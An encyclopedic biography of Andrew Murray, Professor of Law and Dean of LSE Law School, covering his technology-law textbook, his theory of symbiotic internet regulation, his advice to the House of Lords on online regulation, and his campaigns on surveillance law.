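# Andrew Murray, Professor of Law at the London School of Economics: Career and Work on Technology Law

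## Education, academic posts and teaching at LSE

Andrew Murray is a professor of law at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) and Dean of LSE Law School. He specialises in information technology law, the law on computers, digital networks and data, including privacy, online speech, copyright and electronic commerce. He has written about internet regulation since 2000 and artificial intelligence (AI) since 2015. His textbook, *Information Technology Law: The Law and Society*, came out in 2010 and reached its fifth edition in 2023.

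Information technology law has unclear boundaries because it draws on most of the older branches of law. It covers libel on social media, domain name disputes, prosecutions for hacking and the transfer of customer records from Europe to the United States. Linklater (2014), in a review of *Information Technology Law*, called the subject a "swarming assemblage of topics", each big enough for its own book.

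### Edinburgh, Stirling and London

Murray graduated from the University of Edinburgh with an honours degree in law, an LLB (Hons), in 1994. According to a biographical note on the European Law Blog, he took the one-year Postgraduate Diploma in Legal Practice in 1994–95 and then spent a year as a research assistant in Edinburgh's Department of Private Law. Private law governs dealings between individuals or companies, such as contracts and the ownership of property, and his LSE profile still lists "traditional property models" among his research interests, alongside intellectual property and human rights online. He became a lecturer in law at the University of Stirling in 1996 and moved to LSE in September 2000.

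The author note to Murray's 2006 book *The Regulation of Cyberspace* gives his post at LSE as Senior Lecturer in IT and Internet Law. By the second edition of his textbook, in 2013, he was Professor of Law, so LSE promoted him to a chair at some point in those seven years. His full title is now Professor of Law with particular reference to New Media and Technology Law.

Murray was a visiting professor at the Computer/Law Institute of VU Amsterdam in autumn 2014. He then held visiting professorships in Paris, at the Ecole de Droit, the law school of Sciences Po, in spring 2015 and at the Paris School of International Affairs in spring 2017. His LSE profile also lists him as a visiting professor at the Amsterdam Law and Technology Institute.

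Murray announced on Bluesky on 18 November 2024 that his colleagues had elected him to succeed David Kershaw as Dean of LSE Law School from 1 September 2025. LSE's publications are consistent with that date. The editorial in LSE Law's magazine, *Ratio* (2025), refers on 20 September 2025 to Kershaw's deanship as finished, and the notice for LSE Law School's *Law, Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an event on 7 October, gives Murray's title as Dean. Later that autumn he, as Dean, welcomed the political philosopher Lea Ypi to the school in a statement that LSE (2025) published. LSE Law School's *People* page lists two associate deans under him, Kai Möller for education and Emmanuel Voyiakis for faculty development.

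### Technology law at LSE

LSE's undergraduate law degree includes a course called Information Technology and the Law, which is also the subject of Murray's textbook. In a 2022 teaching assessment, a student called him "The Alexa of Cyberlaw", a phrase he put on his Bluesky profile. He has also taken an interest in how lawyers learn. He sat on the executive of the British and Irish Law, Education and Technology Association from 2001 to 2004, and in 2015 he published an article on the value of analogue teaching tools in a digital setting.

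Much of the school's research in the field is done in its Law, Technology and Society group. Murray was the group's director by 2018, when the publisher of his book with the legal scholar Chris Reed described him as such. LSE Law's *LTS Research directory* lists sub-groups led by Emily Jackson, a medical lawyer, on medicine; Pablo Ibáñez Colomo on competition and platforms; Eva Micheler and a colleague on financial and legal technology; and Murray on AI, ethics and governance.

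It is less certain whether he has kept these roles as Dean. The directory is recent enough to include two assistant professors who arrived in September 2025, Damian Clifford and Neli Frost, and it still lists Murray as head of both the group and the sub-group. But his entry also lists him as a member of a Law Society taskforce that he left in 2020, according to his LSE profile, so the entry is probably some years old. LSE has not named a successor.

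His work with the group is best documented for 2023/24, when it was one of the school's nine research "hubs" and he was its convener. According to LSE's *Ratio* (2024), regulators from Britain, the European Union and four of its member states attended a workshop in January 2024 on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Other events had less to do with computers, including one on the Oceans Treaty and another on the World Health Organization's pandemic accord. The hub also hosted Lord Justice Arnold, one of the judges in the copyright case *THJ v Sheridan*, to discuss that decision, and took in two visiting research students, from the European University Institute and Stanford.

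LSE students could attend a class on AI in practice with Bruce Braude of Deloitte Legal, an informal session on the EU's AI Act, and a round table on big data with the media scholar Nick Couldry.

The same issue of the magazine carried an interview in which Murray explained generative AI to his colleague Alex Evans, a tax lawyer. Evans had asked Microsoft's Copilot to write Murray's biography, at Murray's suggestion. Murray found it accurate, "if a little unimaginative", and much better than what such tools had produced a year earlier. Evans pointed out that Copilot had missed Murray's 2020 lecture on law and human agency, which Murray thinks is probably his most important paper on AI.

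Murray explained the technology for lawyers with no technical training. He told Evans that a large language model predicts which words are most likely to come next, much like predictive text on a phone but based on far more writing. He attributed the poor referencing of early 2024 tools to their reading a document's main text and footnotes as separate texts, which they could not match afterwards. That would explain a passage separated from its source. It explains less well the invented cases that some lawyers had presented in court, since a program that predicts plausible words can produce a plausible case name that comes from no document.

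Murray expected AI to change the shape of the legal profession rather than shrink it, and to do so sooner in law firms than at the Bar, where the work is more individual. He saw a growing place for what he called the legal technician, who trains the software and works on its data, and he was sure that some LSE graduates would take such jobs. He also mentioned that Lord Justice Birss had used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment. In October 2025, as Dean, Murray brought Birss to the school to talk to staff and students about law and AI.

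### *Information Technology Law* and its editions

Oxford University Press published the first edition of the textbook, *Information technology law*, in 2010. LSE's catalogue entry describes it as the first textbook to examine systematically how UK law and legal process interact with the "information society". Its premise is that the established legal order developed to serve a physical society, and that digitisation upsets assumptions lawyers had seldom needed to state. The book therefore begins with the move "from atoms to bits" rather than with statutes. A printed book is rivalrous, because one person's use of it interferes with another's. Rules made for printed books may not suit digital files, which are nonrivalrous because copying one leaves the original in place.

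The book covers many topics, and Linklater found that the idea of society unifies them. She noted that Murray asks of each one how the law developed in its traditional setting, how courts have extended it or might extend it to the digital setting, and what difficulties the wider social and policy debate suggests.

The defamation chapter in the fifth edition, for example, begins with the ordinary tort, the civil wrong of damaging a person's reputation by a published statement, and the defences to it. It then covers *Dow Jones v Gutnick*, an Australian case about where an online article counts as published, and the liability of intermediaries, such as the internet provider in *Godfrey v Demon Internet*. The chapter ends with social media, so students learn the old rule before seeing where it is hard to apply.

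Linklater, then a doctoral candidate at the European University Institute, thought the method worked better in the chapters on speech and social networking, where readers could see clearly how regulation deals with people's behaviour, than in those on software and databases, which put more emphasis on technology forcing new rules into being. She thought the book best suited master's and honours students in the UK, though Murray uses American and European cases for questions British law has yet to face. She liked his informal use of the first person, as when he mentions that the Murrays are an Apple household, but was puzzled that he elsewhere refers to himself in the third person ("Murray believes").

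Her main concern was that the book was becoming outdated. Since the second edition went to press, the EU's Court of Justice had decided several cases within its scope, including *Google Spain*, the source of the "right to be forgotten", and she could imagine teachers handing out the rulings as supplements. She wondered if an electronic textbook that the author kept updating might suit the subject better. The third edition, published in 2016, moved partly in that direction, with updates after publication, podcasts and a link to Murray's blog, *The IT Lawyer*. Otherwise he has kept the book current by rewriting it, and the successive editions roughly record how the subject grew.

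The first edition of Murray's *Information technology law*, in 2010, singled out copyright in digital products, identity fraud, electronic commerce, and privacy and surveillance as "pressure points". LSE's entry for the 2013 edition adds defamation and the regulation of social networks and platforms. Ambient computing, the idea of computers that fade into everyday surroundings, replaced virtual environments, which the first edition had listed among the challenges of the future.

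The chapter lists show most of what changed in the later editions of Murray's *Information Technology Law*. The table compares the second edition, as it appears in a library catalogue, with the fourth (2019) and fifth editions.

| | 2013 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 602 | 736 | 784 |
| Chapters | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| Chapters on copyright, apart from software | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Chapter on payment | Electronic payments | Electronic payments | Payments, cryptocurrency, and cryptoassets |
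| Chapters on personal data and surveillance | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In 2013, Linklater was surprised to find no mention of Bitcoin. The 2019 edition discusses virtual currencies, blockchain and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement's terms automatically, but the chapter on payment kept its old title. By 2023 the chapter's title included cryptocurrency, and it had sections on how courts treat cryptoassets and on the Law Commission's consultation about digital assets.

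The coverage of privacy grew even more. The 2013 edition had one chapter on data protection and another on personal privacy. The third edition, which followed Edward Snowden's disclosures about state surveillance, replaced the personal privacy chapter with one on surveillance and data retention. The 2023 edition has three chapters on data protection, covering the legal framework, people's rights over their data and the international trade in it. Together with the material on surveillance, they fill about 130 pages. Some of this growth is due to Brexit, because Murray now has to explain both the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart, as well as how data may pass between the two systems.

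AI first appeared in the book indirectly, in a forecast at the end of the second edition. Murray argued that the law had only partly adapted to the interactive web, or "web 2.0", reaching "law 1.5", and that the coming personalised web would require a "law 2.0" able to deal with machines that were less mechanical and more social. His 2015 inaugural lecture addressed machine intelligence directly.

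Yet the fifth edition, published ten years after that forecast, has no chapter on AI and discusses the subject explicitly in two places. The chapter on regulation covers rival theories of who can control life online, from the cyberlibertarians, who doubted that states could, to Murray's own model of symbiotic regulation, and ends with about three pages on algorithmic regulation. The chapter on digital creativity has about eight pages on computer-generated works, mostly on AI authors, with the rest on copyright infringement generated by AI.

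These take up little space in a book of nearly 800 pages, and they cover AI mainly under copyright. Automated decision-making, in which software makes a decision about a person or produces the result an official acts on, does not appear in the book's headings, even in the chapters on data protection. Murray published an article on automated decisions by public bodies the following year.

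## Books and articles on regulating the internet

Much of Murray's research is about who can regulate the internet and how. He uses "regulation" broadly, to mean sustained attempts to change behaviour for a set purpose, through law, markets, social norms or technical design. When he moved to LSE in 2000, scholars were still arguing about whether states had any right to regulate the internet, and his theory drew on both sides.

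### The dispute over state control

The best-known argument against state regulation of the internet is the "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", which the American writer John Perry Barlow published in 1996. Barlow and other cyber-libertarians held that the internet was outside any country's territory, so governments had no moral authority there and users should make their own laws. David Johnson and David Post turned this into a legal argument the same year in their article *Law and Borders*.

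Black and Murray (2019), in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, set out four connected reasons that Johnson and Post had given. A state makes law for the people it controls, so a state that applies its law to the internet also claims control over people who live under other governments. States accept that a state may act against foreign conduct that affects its territory, but online activity affects no country more than another, so no country has a better claim to act. The authority of law also depends on the consent of the people who live under it and on their part in making it, but foreign users have not consented and have no vote. Finally, people have a right to know which laws apply to them, and internet users, unlike travellers, cross borders without noticing.

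Black, a specialist in regulation, and Murray reject most of the cyber-libertarian case. Bandwidth was scarce, and fraud, copyright infringement and death threats did real harm, so states had a reason to act. That does not resolve the cyber-libertarians' argument about consent, which Murray kept and used as the starting point for his own model.

Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, took the other side in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He argued that four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Law works through the threat of punishment, norms through criticism and ostracism, and markets through price. Architecture is the physical world, such as a locked door or a bollard that stops cars from parking. Online, software does the same job. A site that requires a password keeps people out much as a locked door does. Lessig thought that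 states could regulate the internet because a government can order programmers to change the software, and he worried about how much control software might give to states and companies.

### Hybrid forms of control

In *Controlling the New Media* (2002), Murray and Colin Scott, a scholar of regulation who then held posts at the Australian National University and LSE, accepted Lessig's four forms of control but thought he had described them too narrowly. They borrowed from control theory the idea that any working system of control needs three elements: a standard, a way of gathering information about people's behaviour, and a way of changing that behaviour when it departs from the standard. Lessig had written mostly about standards. The table gives both sets of names and shows how each form of control supplies the three elements.

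| Lessig | Murray and Scott | Standard | Information | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Hierarchy | Laws and other formal rules | Monitoring by agencies or third parties | Enforcement |
| Norms | Community | Social norms | Everyday social contact | Disapproval or ostracism |
| Markets | Competition | Price and quality | Monitoring by scattered buyers and clients | Their combined decisions on what to buy and where to go |
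| Architecture | Design | Features of a product or system | Contact between the feature and its surroundings | The same contact, with no further action |

The new names are broader. Lessig's "law" includes only what states make, but ICANN, the private non-profit body that oversees internet domain names, also issues and enforces formal rules. "Markets" leaves out competition without buying or selling, as when governments relax their rules to attract companies. "Architecture" leaves out administrative design, such as a tax office choosing returns to audit at random, which makes the system harder to exploit without any wall or software. Murray and Scott replaced "norms" because they wanted to keep that word for standards of every kind, including legal ones.

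They also qualified Lessig's claim that architecture enforces itself. A bollard can stop cars from parking without a traffic warden, but somebody had to decide where cars may not park. The panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which guards can see every inmate, combines design with hierarchy because it works only if the guards watch and step in.

Each of the four forms can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations. Murray and Scott left out the one in which all four are absent, because they thought every recognisable area of activity has some regulation. That left four single forms and eleven mixtures. Their more important claim was that mixtures are normal and that even the apparently pure forms usually contain a trace of something else. They therefore thought governments should mostly use formal authority to steer the controls that communities, markets and designers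 already exert, whereas Lessig had put more weight on control from the top. They conceded that the scheme was not a toolkit, since people in one society may resist a control that people in another accept.

Their main example of successful regulation was the treatment of cybersquatters, who registered domain names such as disney.com to sell them to the trade mark's owner. Other internet users disapproved, but ostracism online did not affect the squatters' daily lives, and court orders were hard to enforce across borders. Network Solutions, which then registered the names, wrote a dispute policy into its terms, but the policy required the trade mark owner to get a court order, and buying the name was often cheaper than suing. ICANN's later policy replaced the court with low-cost online arbitration. Everyone who registers a name must agree to this policy by contract, so it binds them even if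 they move to another country.

Critics said that the policy favoured trade mark owners and let some of them take names from legitimate holders. Murray and Scott saw signs of a better balance in three recent decisions that let critics keep domain names combining a famous name with the word "sucks", though three cases are thin evidence of a trend. Murray and Scott were more sceptical of ICANN's attempt to ease the shortage of good .com names through competition. ICANN had announced seven new endings, including .biz and .info, in November 2000, and they expected owners of .com names to register the same names under the new endings. Businesses wanted .com names for their prestige, as they did a Wall Street address.

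### DVD copy protection

Murray and Scott's fullest example of a community resisting control concerns the DVD. Film studios wanted to sell films on disc without making them easy to copy, so the manufacturers Matsushita and Toshiba developed the Content Scramble System (CSS), which the industry adopted in 1996. CSS encrypts the sound and pictures, and a player can decrypt them only with a series of keys, some on the disc and some in the player. People could still duplicate a whole encrypted disc, but CSS prevented them from moving the film to a hard drive or a web server.

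The industry licensed CSS only for Windows, Macintosh and dedicated DVD players, so people who used Linux, a free operating system, could not play discs they had bought. A campaign began to break the weak 40-bit code. In September 1999 an anonymous German hacker and a member of a group called Drink or Die each broke it independently. DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption, soon spread across the web.

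Universal Studios then used the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which gives copy protection legal backing, to win injunctions against people distributing DeCSS from American websites. Hundreds of other sites kept offering the program. One defendant took down his link and told visitors to type "DeCSS" into a search engine instead. When the industry changed its encryption, hackers wrote more powerful tools.

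Lessig feared that laws like this would give copyright owners perfect control. Murray and Scott thought him too pessimistic, and called the studios' victory pyrrhic. In their view, the studios still had the upper hand in 2002 mainly because few homes had broadband fast enough to share films. Design had worked only while the people it restrained lacked the means or the motive to get round it, so once fast broadband spread, the industry would have to win its customers' support or rely much more heavily on the law.

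### Symbiotic regulation

Lessig drew the internet user as a single dot with four constraints pressing on it from outside, and called it the "pathetic dot". Murray (2007), in *The Regulation of Cyberspace*, which LSE's lists date to 2006, argued that users belong to a network of people who talk to one another, and that much of the pressure on each of them comes from the others. A social norm has force because members of a group enforce it, and a price reflects what many buyers have decided. Law needs the consent of the governed, as Johnson and Post had said. Murray treated hierarchy, competition and community as the primary forms of control and design as subordinate to them, because people in those relationships decide what to build and whether to accept it.

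A new rule changes the network it enters. Some people obey it and others complain, leave or write a program to defeat it, and each response changes the situation for everyone else. Any balance that results is temporary, because a new technology, a powerful newcomer or a change to a seemingly unrelated rule can upset it.

Murray took one part of his explanation from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described law, the economy and other parts of society as systems that reproduce themselves through their own communications. According to this theory, called autopoiesis, an outsider can disturb a system but cannot dictate its response. For example, a company may treat a fine as just another business cost, even though the legislator meant it as a condemnation. The other part came from system dynamics, a method of modelling how feedback changes a system over time. In *Symbiotic regulation*,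 published in an American law journal, Murray (2009) returned to the model and offered it to regulators as well as theorists.

In *The Regulation of Cyberspace*, Murray contrasts disruptive regulation with symbiotic regulation. A disruptive regulator imposes a rule on a network with little regard for its existing relationships. Symbiotic regulation gives everyone in the network, including those being regulated, "an opportunity to shape the evolutionary development of their environment", a phrase that Black and Murray quote.

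Under the model, a regulator should first map who takes part in the network, how they communicate and how they are likely to react. It can then choose a measure that enough of them have reason to support. Once the measure is in force, the regulator watches the response and adjusts the measure if people do not behave as it hoped.

Murray developed this model after the article with Scott, but the DVD case is a good test of it. A map of the people who played DVDs would have included Linux users who had paid for films they could not watch. The industry could have removed one reason for breaking the code by licensing a Linux player. People who wanted to copy films would still have had a reason to break it, so a symbiotic approach might have delayed DeCSS without preventing it.

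The book has two case studies on how online communities influence their members. In 2005, people who had obtained free tickets to the Live 8 charity concerts offered them for sale on eBay, and the company withdrew the listings after an outcry in which some of its users made spoof bids. Murray contrasts this with child pornography on peer-to-peer networks, where users exchange files directly. He accepts that markets and communities sometimes fail, particularly when online activity harms people offline, and that limited intervention is then justified.

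The regulator has to predict how a large and changing network will react, which is difficult in practice. Murray acknowledged this, and called his last chapter "Embracing Uncertainty".

Selby (2007) reviewed the book for an Australian law journal in *Book Review*, calling it excellent and recommending it to academics, lobbyists and policy-makers. He particularly liked its history of copyright, which begins in 1583, while other scholars usually start with the Statute of Anne of 1710. He regretted that the book drew on no non-Western thinkers, although it was intended to look beyond the United States.

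Selby's main criticism was that Murray portrayed regulators as consciously designing their systems, and so understated how much well-organised interests pressure regulators. His example was the power of VeriSign, which runs the .com registry, in negotiations with ICANN over renewing its contract. This is a serious objection to the symbiotic model, in which everyone from a Linux user to a film studio has some chance to shape the rules, but the chances may be very unequal. Murray's later account is closer to Selby's view. Black and Murray wrote that by about 2010, effective regulation of the internet had passed to a few large platforms, such as Facebook and Amazon, which acted "within their own spheres as private nation states".

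### The authority of law online

In *Rethinking the Jurisprudence of Cyberspace* (2018), Murray and Chris Reed address the problem that people may obey a rule that has no legitimate authority over them. Their main question is what gives a law authority over users whom the lawmaker can hardly compel.

A dispute over Yahoo, which Murray and Scott mentioned in 2002, shows why the question is difficult. A French court applied French law to the company but could not make an American court enforce its order. Two French organisations campaigning against antisemitism and racism had won the order in Paris in November 2000. A year later, a federal judge in California held that it was unenforceable in the United States because it would chill speech protected by the American constitution.

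According to LSE, Reed and Murray's book examines how laws can gain legitimacy in cyberspace and the limits of the law's authority there. Reed had already written about what makes a law worthy of respect online. On this approach, a lawmaker with little power to punish foreign users needs to give them a reason to think its law deserves obedience. Johnson and Post had concluded from the lack of consent that states should stay out, but Reed and Murray treated legitimacy as something a state's law might still gain.

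The book fits the symbiotic model fairly well, since both depend on how users respond to a rule. But the two can differ, because a platform may know its users well enough to steer them very effectively, and that alone doesn't give it the right to do so.

Murray and Mark Leiser, another scholar of internet regulation, argued in *The role of non-state actors and institutions* (Leiser and Murray, 2016) that technology without borders weakens the traditional basis on which states regulate activity in their own territory.

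### Child protection and the limits of design

Nearly a decade later, in *Rethinking Safety-by-Design and Techno-Solutionism*, Leiser and Murray (2025) examined two recent attempts to make platforms use technology to police child sexual abuse material. They criticised "techno-solutionism", the belief that technology can fix problems whose causes are largely social, but did not object to safety by design, which means building safeguards into a product to prevent harm. They traced safety by design to Britain's Factories Act of 1844, which made mill owners fence off dangerous machinery, and credited later design rules with part of the fall in deaths on British building sites, from about ten per 100,000 workers in 1994 to 2.1 in 2022/23.

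The European Commission's proposal of May 2022 would make platforms assess and reduce the risk that people will use their services to share abuse material or groom children. If a significant risk remained, a national authority could ask a court or similar body for a detection order, which would require the platform to scan users' communications, including private messages.

Leiser and Murray doubt that the software is good enough. Image classifiers can't reliably tell a 16-year-old from a 19-year-old, and text classifiers often miss context. Groomers tend to write in an ordinary, friendly tone, and the most important messages may be about where to meet. Errors could lead the police to investigate innocent people while offenders go unnoticed. Scanning encrypted messages would also weaken everyone's privacy, and a government might later extend the scanning to political dissent.

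Drawing on the 2002 article, they make the more general point that police and prosecutors can decide not to pursue a case, and a jury can acquit, but a design that enforces itself leaves no such choice. For example, a speed bump slows a police car as well as the teenager it is chasing.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 shows why that choice can matter. The age of consent in England and Wales is sixteen, but an indecent image of anyone under eighteen is illegal. A couple aged sixteen may therefore lawfully have sex, but one of them may commit an offence by taking an intimate photograph of the other. Few such pictures reached the police when reporting was voluntary. The Act requires platforms to report the material they detect to the National Crime Agency, and Leiser and Murray predict that automatic detection will expose many teenagers to investigation. When they wrote, the regulator, Ofcom,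 had not yet accredited any scanning technology. Members of the European Parliament had voted in 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, from detection orders.

The authors would use different methods for different material:

- For images that investigators have already identified, they favour hash-matching, in which software compares a digital fingerprint of each file with a database of known images. They describe this as an exact match. In fact PhotoDNA, one of the tools they name, also recognises altered copies, so errors are rare but possible.
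- For new or AI-generated images, they want detection to concentrate on services where the risk is demonstrably high, with human reviewers and independent oversight.
- For grooming, they rely more on people. They suggest educating users, prompting them during a conversation, moderating in real time and working more closely with the police.

These proposals largely keep the earlier model, in which design is one form of control among several. The advice on grooming draws on Murray's "network communitarianism", a label it applies to *The Regulation of Cyberspace*. The proposals put more emphasis on platforms as gatekeepers and on courts and other independent bodies that can check those platforms, which partly addresses Selby's worry about powerful interests.

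Murray's views on protecting children have also become less optimistic. In 2002 he and Scott wrote that AOL's family accounts, combined with filtering software such as Net Nanny, offered a "relatively successful solution" to children's access to adult sites, but they saw no way to stop adults from posing as children in chatrooms. The 2025 article offers several partial measures against that second danger, but no single remedy.

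Murray has since written "Tech law: local and global governance", a chapter in the *Cambridge Handbook of the Governance of Technology*, which LSE dates to 2026. The bookseller Wildy lists it in the opening part, "Discontent with Law's Governance", alongside chapters by Roger Brownsword on law's imperfect governance and Iris Eisenberger on technology's self-governance. The title recalls the problem Johnson and Post raised in 1996, of how states can make law for a network without borders.

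## Advisory, editorial and public policy work

Murray has worked on internet regulation outside the university since 2002, when he began deciding disputes over .uk domain names. In 2018 a House of Lords committee appointed him specialist adviser to its inquiry into whether Britain should do more to regulate the internet, which was his most prominent public role. Before that he organised academics who wanted Parliament to examine surveillance powers more closely.

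### The House of Lords inquiry

Parliamentary committees appoint specialist advisers when they need expertise in a subject. Under House of Commons rules, as recorded by UK Parliament, advisers supply information that is not readily available and "elucidate matters of complexity". The Lords use them in much the same way. The notice for a later inquiry, in the University of Portsmouth's *Lords Special Inquiry Home-Based Working Committee* (2025), advertised for someone to help members "interrogate and analyse" their evidence. The pay is modest, with a typical rate of £240 to £280 a day in the mid-2010s, according to Parallel Parliament. Committee members agree the final report, so its recommendations are theirs rather than the adviser's.

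The inquiry began under the title "The Internet: to regulate or not to regulate?" According to LSE's *Professor Andrew Murray to advise House of Lords on internet regulation* (2018), the committee wanted to know whether better self-regulation or the general law would be enough, or whether Britain needed a new framework. It received over 100 written submissions and, from July 2018 to January 2019, questioned witnesses including Google, Facebook and Twitter.

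The House of Lords Communications Committee published the result of its inquiry, *Regulating in a digital world*, on 9 March 2019. The members thanked Murray for "expert advice throughout our inquiry" but did not say what he had advised.

Criminal and civil law generally apply online as they do elsewhere, so the committee rejected the idea that the internet was a lawless "Wild West". But more than a dozen regulators each dealt with part of the digital world, nobody oversaw the whole, and no regulator was specifically responsible for what users posted. The committee also concluded that self-regulation by social media platforms was failing. Facebook and Instagram, with about three billion users between them, had only around 30,000 moderators.

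The committee proposed ten principles for all internet regulation: parity, accountability, transparency, openness, privacy, ethical design, recognition of childhood, respect for human rights and equality, education, and democratic accountability. Parity means that rules should achieve equivalent results online and offline. For example, because shops may not sell pornographic films to children, websites that supply such films should have to check their users' ages.

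A new body, the Digital Authority, would look for gaps between the existing regulators and could instruct them to deal with particular problems. The regulators' chief executives would sit on its board with independent members, one of whom would chair it. The authority would report to the Cabinet Office and, every quarter, to a new joint committee of both Houses of Parliament.

For online platforms, the committee mainly recommended a statutory duty of care, an idea it took from Lorna Woods, a law professor at Essex, and William Perrin of the Carnegie UK Trust. They compared a social media site to an office, bar or theme park, whose owner must take reasonable steps to keep visitors safe. A regulator would act against a platform whose systems failed, but would not hold it responsible for each harmful post. The regulator would also monitor harms and work with companies and civil society to reduce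 them in a continuing cycle. This cycle resembles Murray's symbiotic regulation, but the committee credited it to Woods and Perrin.

Several witnesses worried about free speech. Paul Bernal, a lawyer at the University of East Anglia, warned that nervous platforms might refuse to host anything controversial. The Internet Society said strict liability for users' posts might entrench large companies, which could afford lawyers and filtering software more easily than small ones. The committee agreed that strict liability would chill speech, because software could not identify illegal content accurately. But it still wanted Ofcom, which would enforce the duty of care, to hear appeals against moderation decisions. That would have drawn Ofcom into the disputes over individual posts that Woods and Perrin had tried to avoid.

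The committee also recommended that the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audit the riskiest uses of algorithms. It wanted users to be able to ask a company what it had inferred from their behaviour, as well as what data it held. It also called for a public-interest test for mergers that might give a large company a monopoly of data.

### The government's reply and later law

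The government replied in May 2019. It called the recommendations "closely aligned with the Government's approach", according to the law firm Wiggin's *Government responds to House of Lords Communications Committee’s report*. The government had already published its own plans in the Online Harms White Paper, including a duty of care and an independent regulator. It also promised that the new rules would not affect journalism.

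The government was less keen on the Digital Authority. Hansard's *Regulating in a Digital World (Communications Committee Report)* (2019) records that in the Lords debate of 12 June the minister, Lord Ashton of Hyde, agreed that regulators needed better coordination but feared that creating a new body would take too long. He said twice that the government was "carefully considering" the matter, which Lord Stevenson of Balmacara said "did not seem to advance the argument very much".

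Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Competition and Markets Authority then chose a more modest solution, forming the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in July 2020. The Financial Conduct Authority joined in April 2021. The forum has no statutory powers and cannot give its members orders.

The same committee, by then called the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, returned to the subject in *Digital regulation* (2021). Murray, this time a witness, was among those who thought the forum an early step in the right direction. The forum argued that another authority would duplicate work and compete for scarce experts. The committee replied that the forum had no rigorous way to settle conflicts between regulators, and proposed turning it into a statutory Digital Regulation Board with an independent chair. It also repeated its call for a joint committee of Parliament.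 The government accepted the need for closer coordination and more work on spotting new risks, according to WiredGov's *Government responds to Committee’s report on digital regulation* (2022).

The duty of care fared better. Lord Ashton had said in 2019 that the need for speed might rule out detailed scrutiny of a draft bill, but three parliamentary committees examined a draft, and the Online Safety Act did not become law until October 2023. It places duties of care on platforms and makes Ofcom enforce them, as the committee had recommended, though Ofcom does not hear individual users' appeals. The Act goes further than the committee in one respect, by covering private messaging as well as services where the public can openly post and view material.

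It is hard to say how much of this is due to the inquiry. Woods and Perrin had published their proposal earlier, and the government was preparing its White Paper while the committee sat. The committee added cross-party support for an idea ministers were already considering, but its most distinctive proposal, the Digital Authority, never became law.

Murray also gave evidence to the committee on 13 April 2021 for its inquiry into freedom of expression online. LSE noted that the resulting report cited him extensively and made several recommendations in line with his evidence. That evidence is public, unlike most advisers' advice, so his influence on the report is easier to trace.

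### Saudi Arabia's e-commerce law

Murray advised the Saudi Ministry of Commerce and Investment from 2018 to 2020 on the kingdom's first law devoted to electronic commerce. According to his LSE profile, he was a specialist adviser on the project and also helped draft the regulations that put the law into effect.

The king approved the law by royal decree on 10 July 2019, and it came into force in late October. It mainly protects customers. According to Al Tamimi & Company's *New E-Commerce Law in Saudi Arabia* (2019), it covers sales to businesses as well as consumers, and applies to sellers whether or not they are in the Saudi commercial register. The regulations followed in January 2020. Al Tamimi & Company's *There's something in your cart* explains that they require businesses registered in the kingdom to register their shopping sites with the ministry, and that they also cover intermediary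 platforms and services that authenticate online shops.

The law also applies to foreign sellers whose sites Saudi consumers can use, so Saudi Arabia may face the same enforcement problem as the French court did in the Yahoo case.

Murray had written about European and American rules on electronic contracts since 2000, so European influence on the law would be unsurprising. Kinsara (2021) compared the law with EU legislation and found European elements "here and there", but also differences from the EU's framework. The article's library record lists Murray, apparently as supervisor, so the article is not a wholly independent assessment.

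### Commissions, taskforces and domain names

During the Lords inquiry, Murray was also a member of LSE's Truth, Trust and Technology Commission, and declared his membership to the committee as an interest. The commission spent a year studying misinformation and the decline of trust in news. The media scholar Sonia Livingstone chaired it, and its other members included the MPs Damian Collins and Chi Onwurah.

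The commission's report, LSE's *Tackling the Information Crisis* (November 2018), recommended an Independent Platform Agency, paid for by a levy on social media and search advertising in Britain. The agency would assess how well platforms regulated themselves and report to Parliament each year on the state of disinformation. The commission also wanted more teaching of media literacy and a statutory code for political advertising.

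The agency would have been a watchdog without a regulator's powers, because the commission feared that a regulator tied to government might start to police the truth. Four months later, the Lords committee proposed letting Ofcom fine platforms. The two inquiries had somewhat different subjects, but Murray took part in both, so neither set of proposals can be assumed to be his own.

From 2018 to 2020 Murray sat on a Law Society taskforce on legal technology, the software that lawyers and their clients use for legal work. The taskforce was part of a government-backed effort to help the industry grow, and according to LSE's *Professor Andrew Murray appointed as a member of the Law Society's LawTech*, its job was to recommend an effective approach to regulation. Murray was also in the advisory network of IMPRESS, a press regulator, and in about 2014 he was on the executive board of Creative Commons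 UK, which promotes licences that let people reuse creative work.

From 2002 to 2008 Murray was a recognised independent expert for Nominet, the company that runs the .uk registry. In a dispute, the expert reads both sides' written arguments and can transfer the domain name if the complainant shows that it has rights in a similar name and that the registration is abusive. The procedure resembles the ICANN arbitration that Murray and Scott had just described in print.

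His LSE profile also lists him as an expert for the International Chamber of Commerce on public interest objections to new domain endings, such as claims that an ending would violate international principles of morality and public order.

### Surveillance law

Murray's most openly political work concerned state surveillance. In April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive that had made telecoms companies keep records of their customers' communications. On 10 July the British government published an emergency bill, the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill, which it said merely preserved existing powers.

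Murray and other specialists in internet law disagreed in an open letter to MPs dated 15 July. The copy in Brown (2014), *'A serious expansion of the British surveillance state'*, lists sixteen names, although Edinburgh Law School counted fifteen. The signatories pointed to clause 4, which let the government order companies outside the United Kingdom to intercept messages and keep or hand over communications data. They asked MPs not to rush the bill, but Parliament passed it on 17 July.

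Murray and Bernal coordinated the next letter, which went to all 650 MPs on 26 May 2015, soon after a general election. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Dear MPs, we need greater scrutiny of surveillance laws* (2015) lists 38 signatories. Some supported stronger surveillance powers and others opposed them, but they agreed that any new powers should come in an Act of Parliament with accurate explanatory notes, so that MPs could debate them fully.

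The letter gave two recent examples of what the signatories wanted to avoid. In February 2015 the Home Office had used a draft code of practice to seek authority for the intelligence services to hack computers. It had also changed the Computer Misuse Act to protect police and intelligence officers from prosecution for hacking, and told Parliament that this was a "clarifying amendment".

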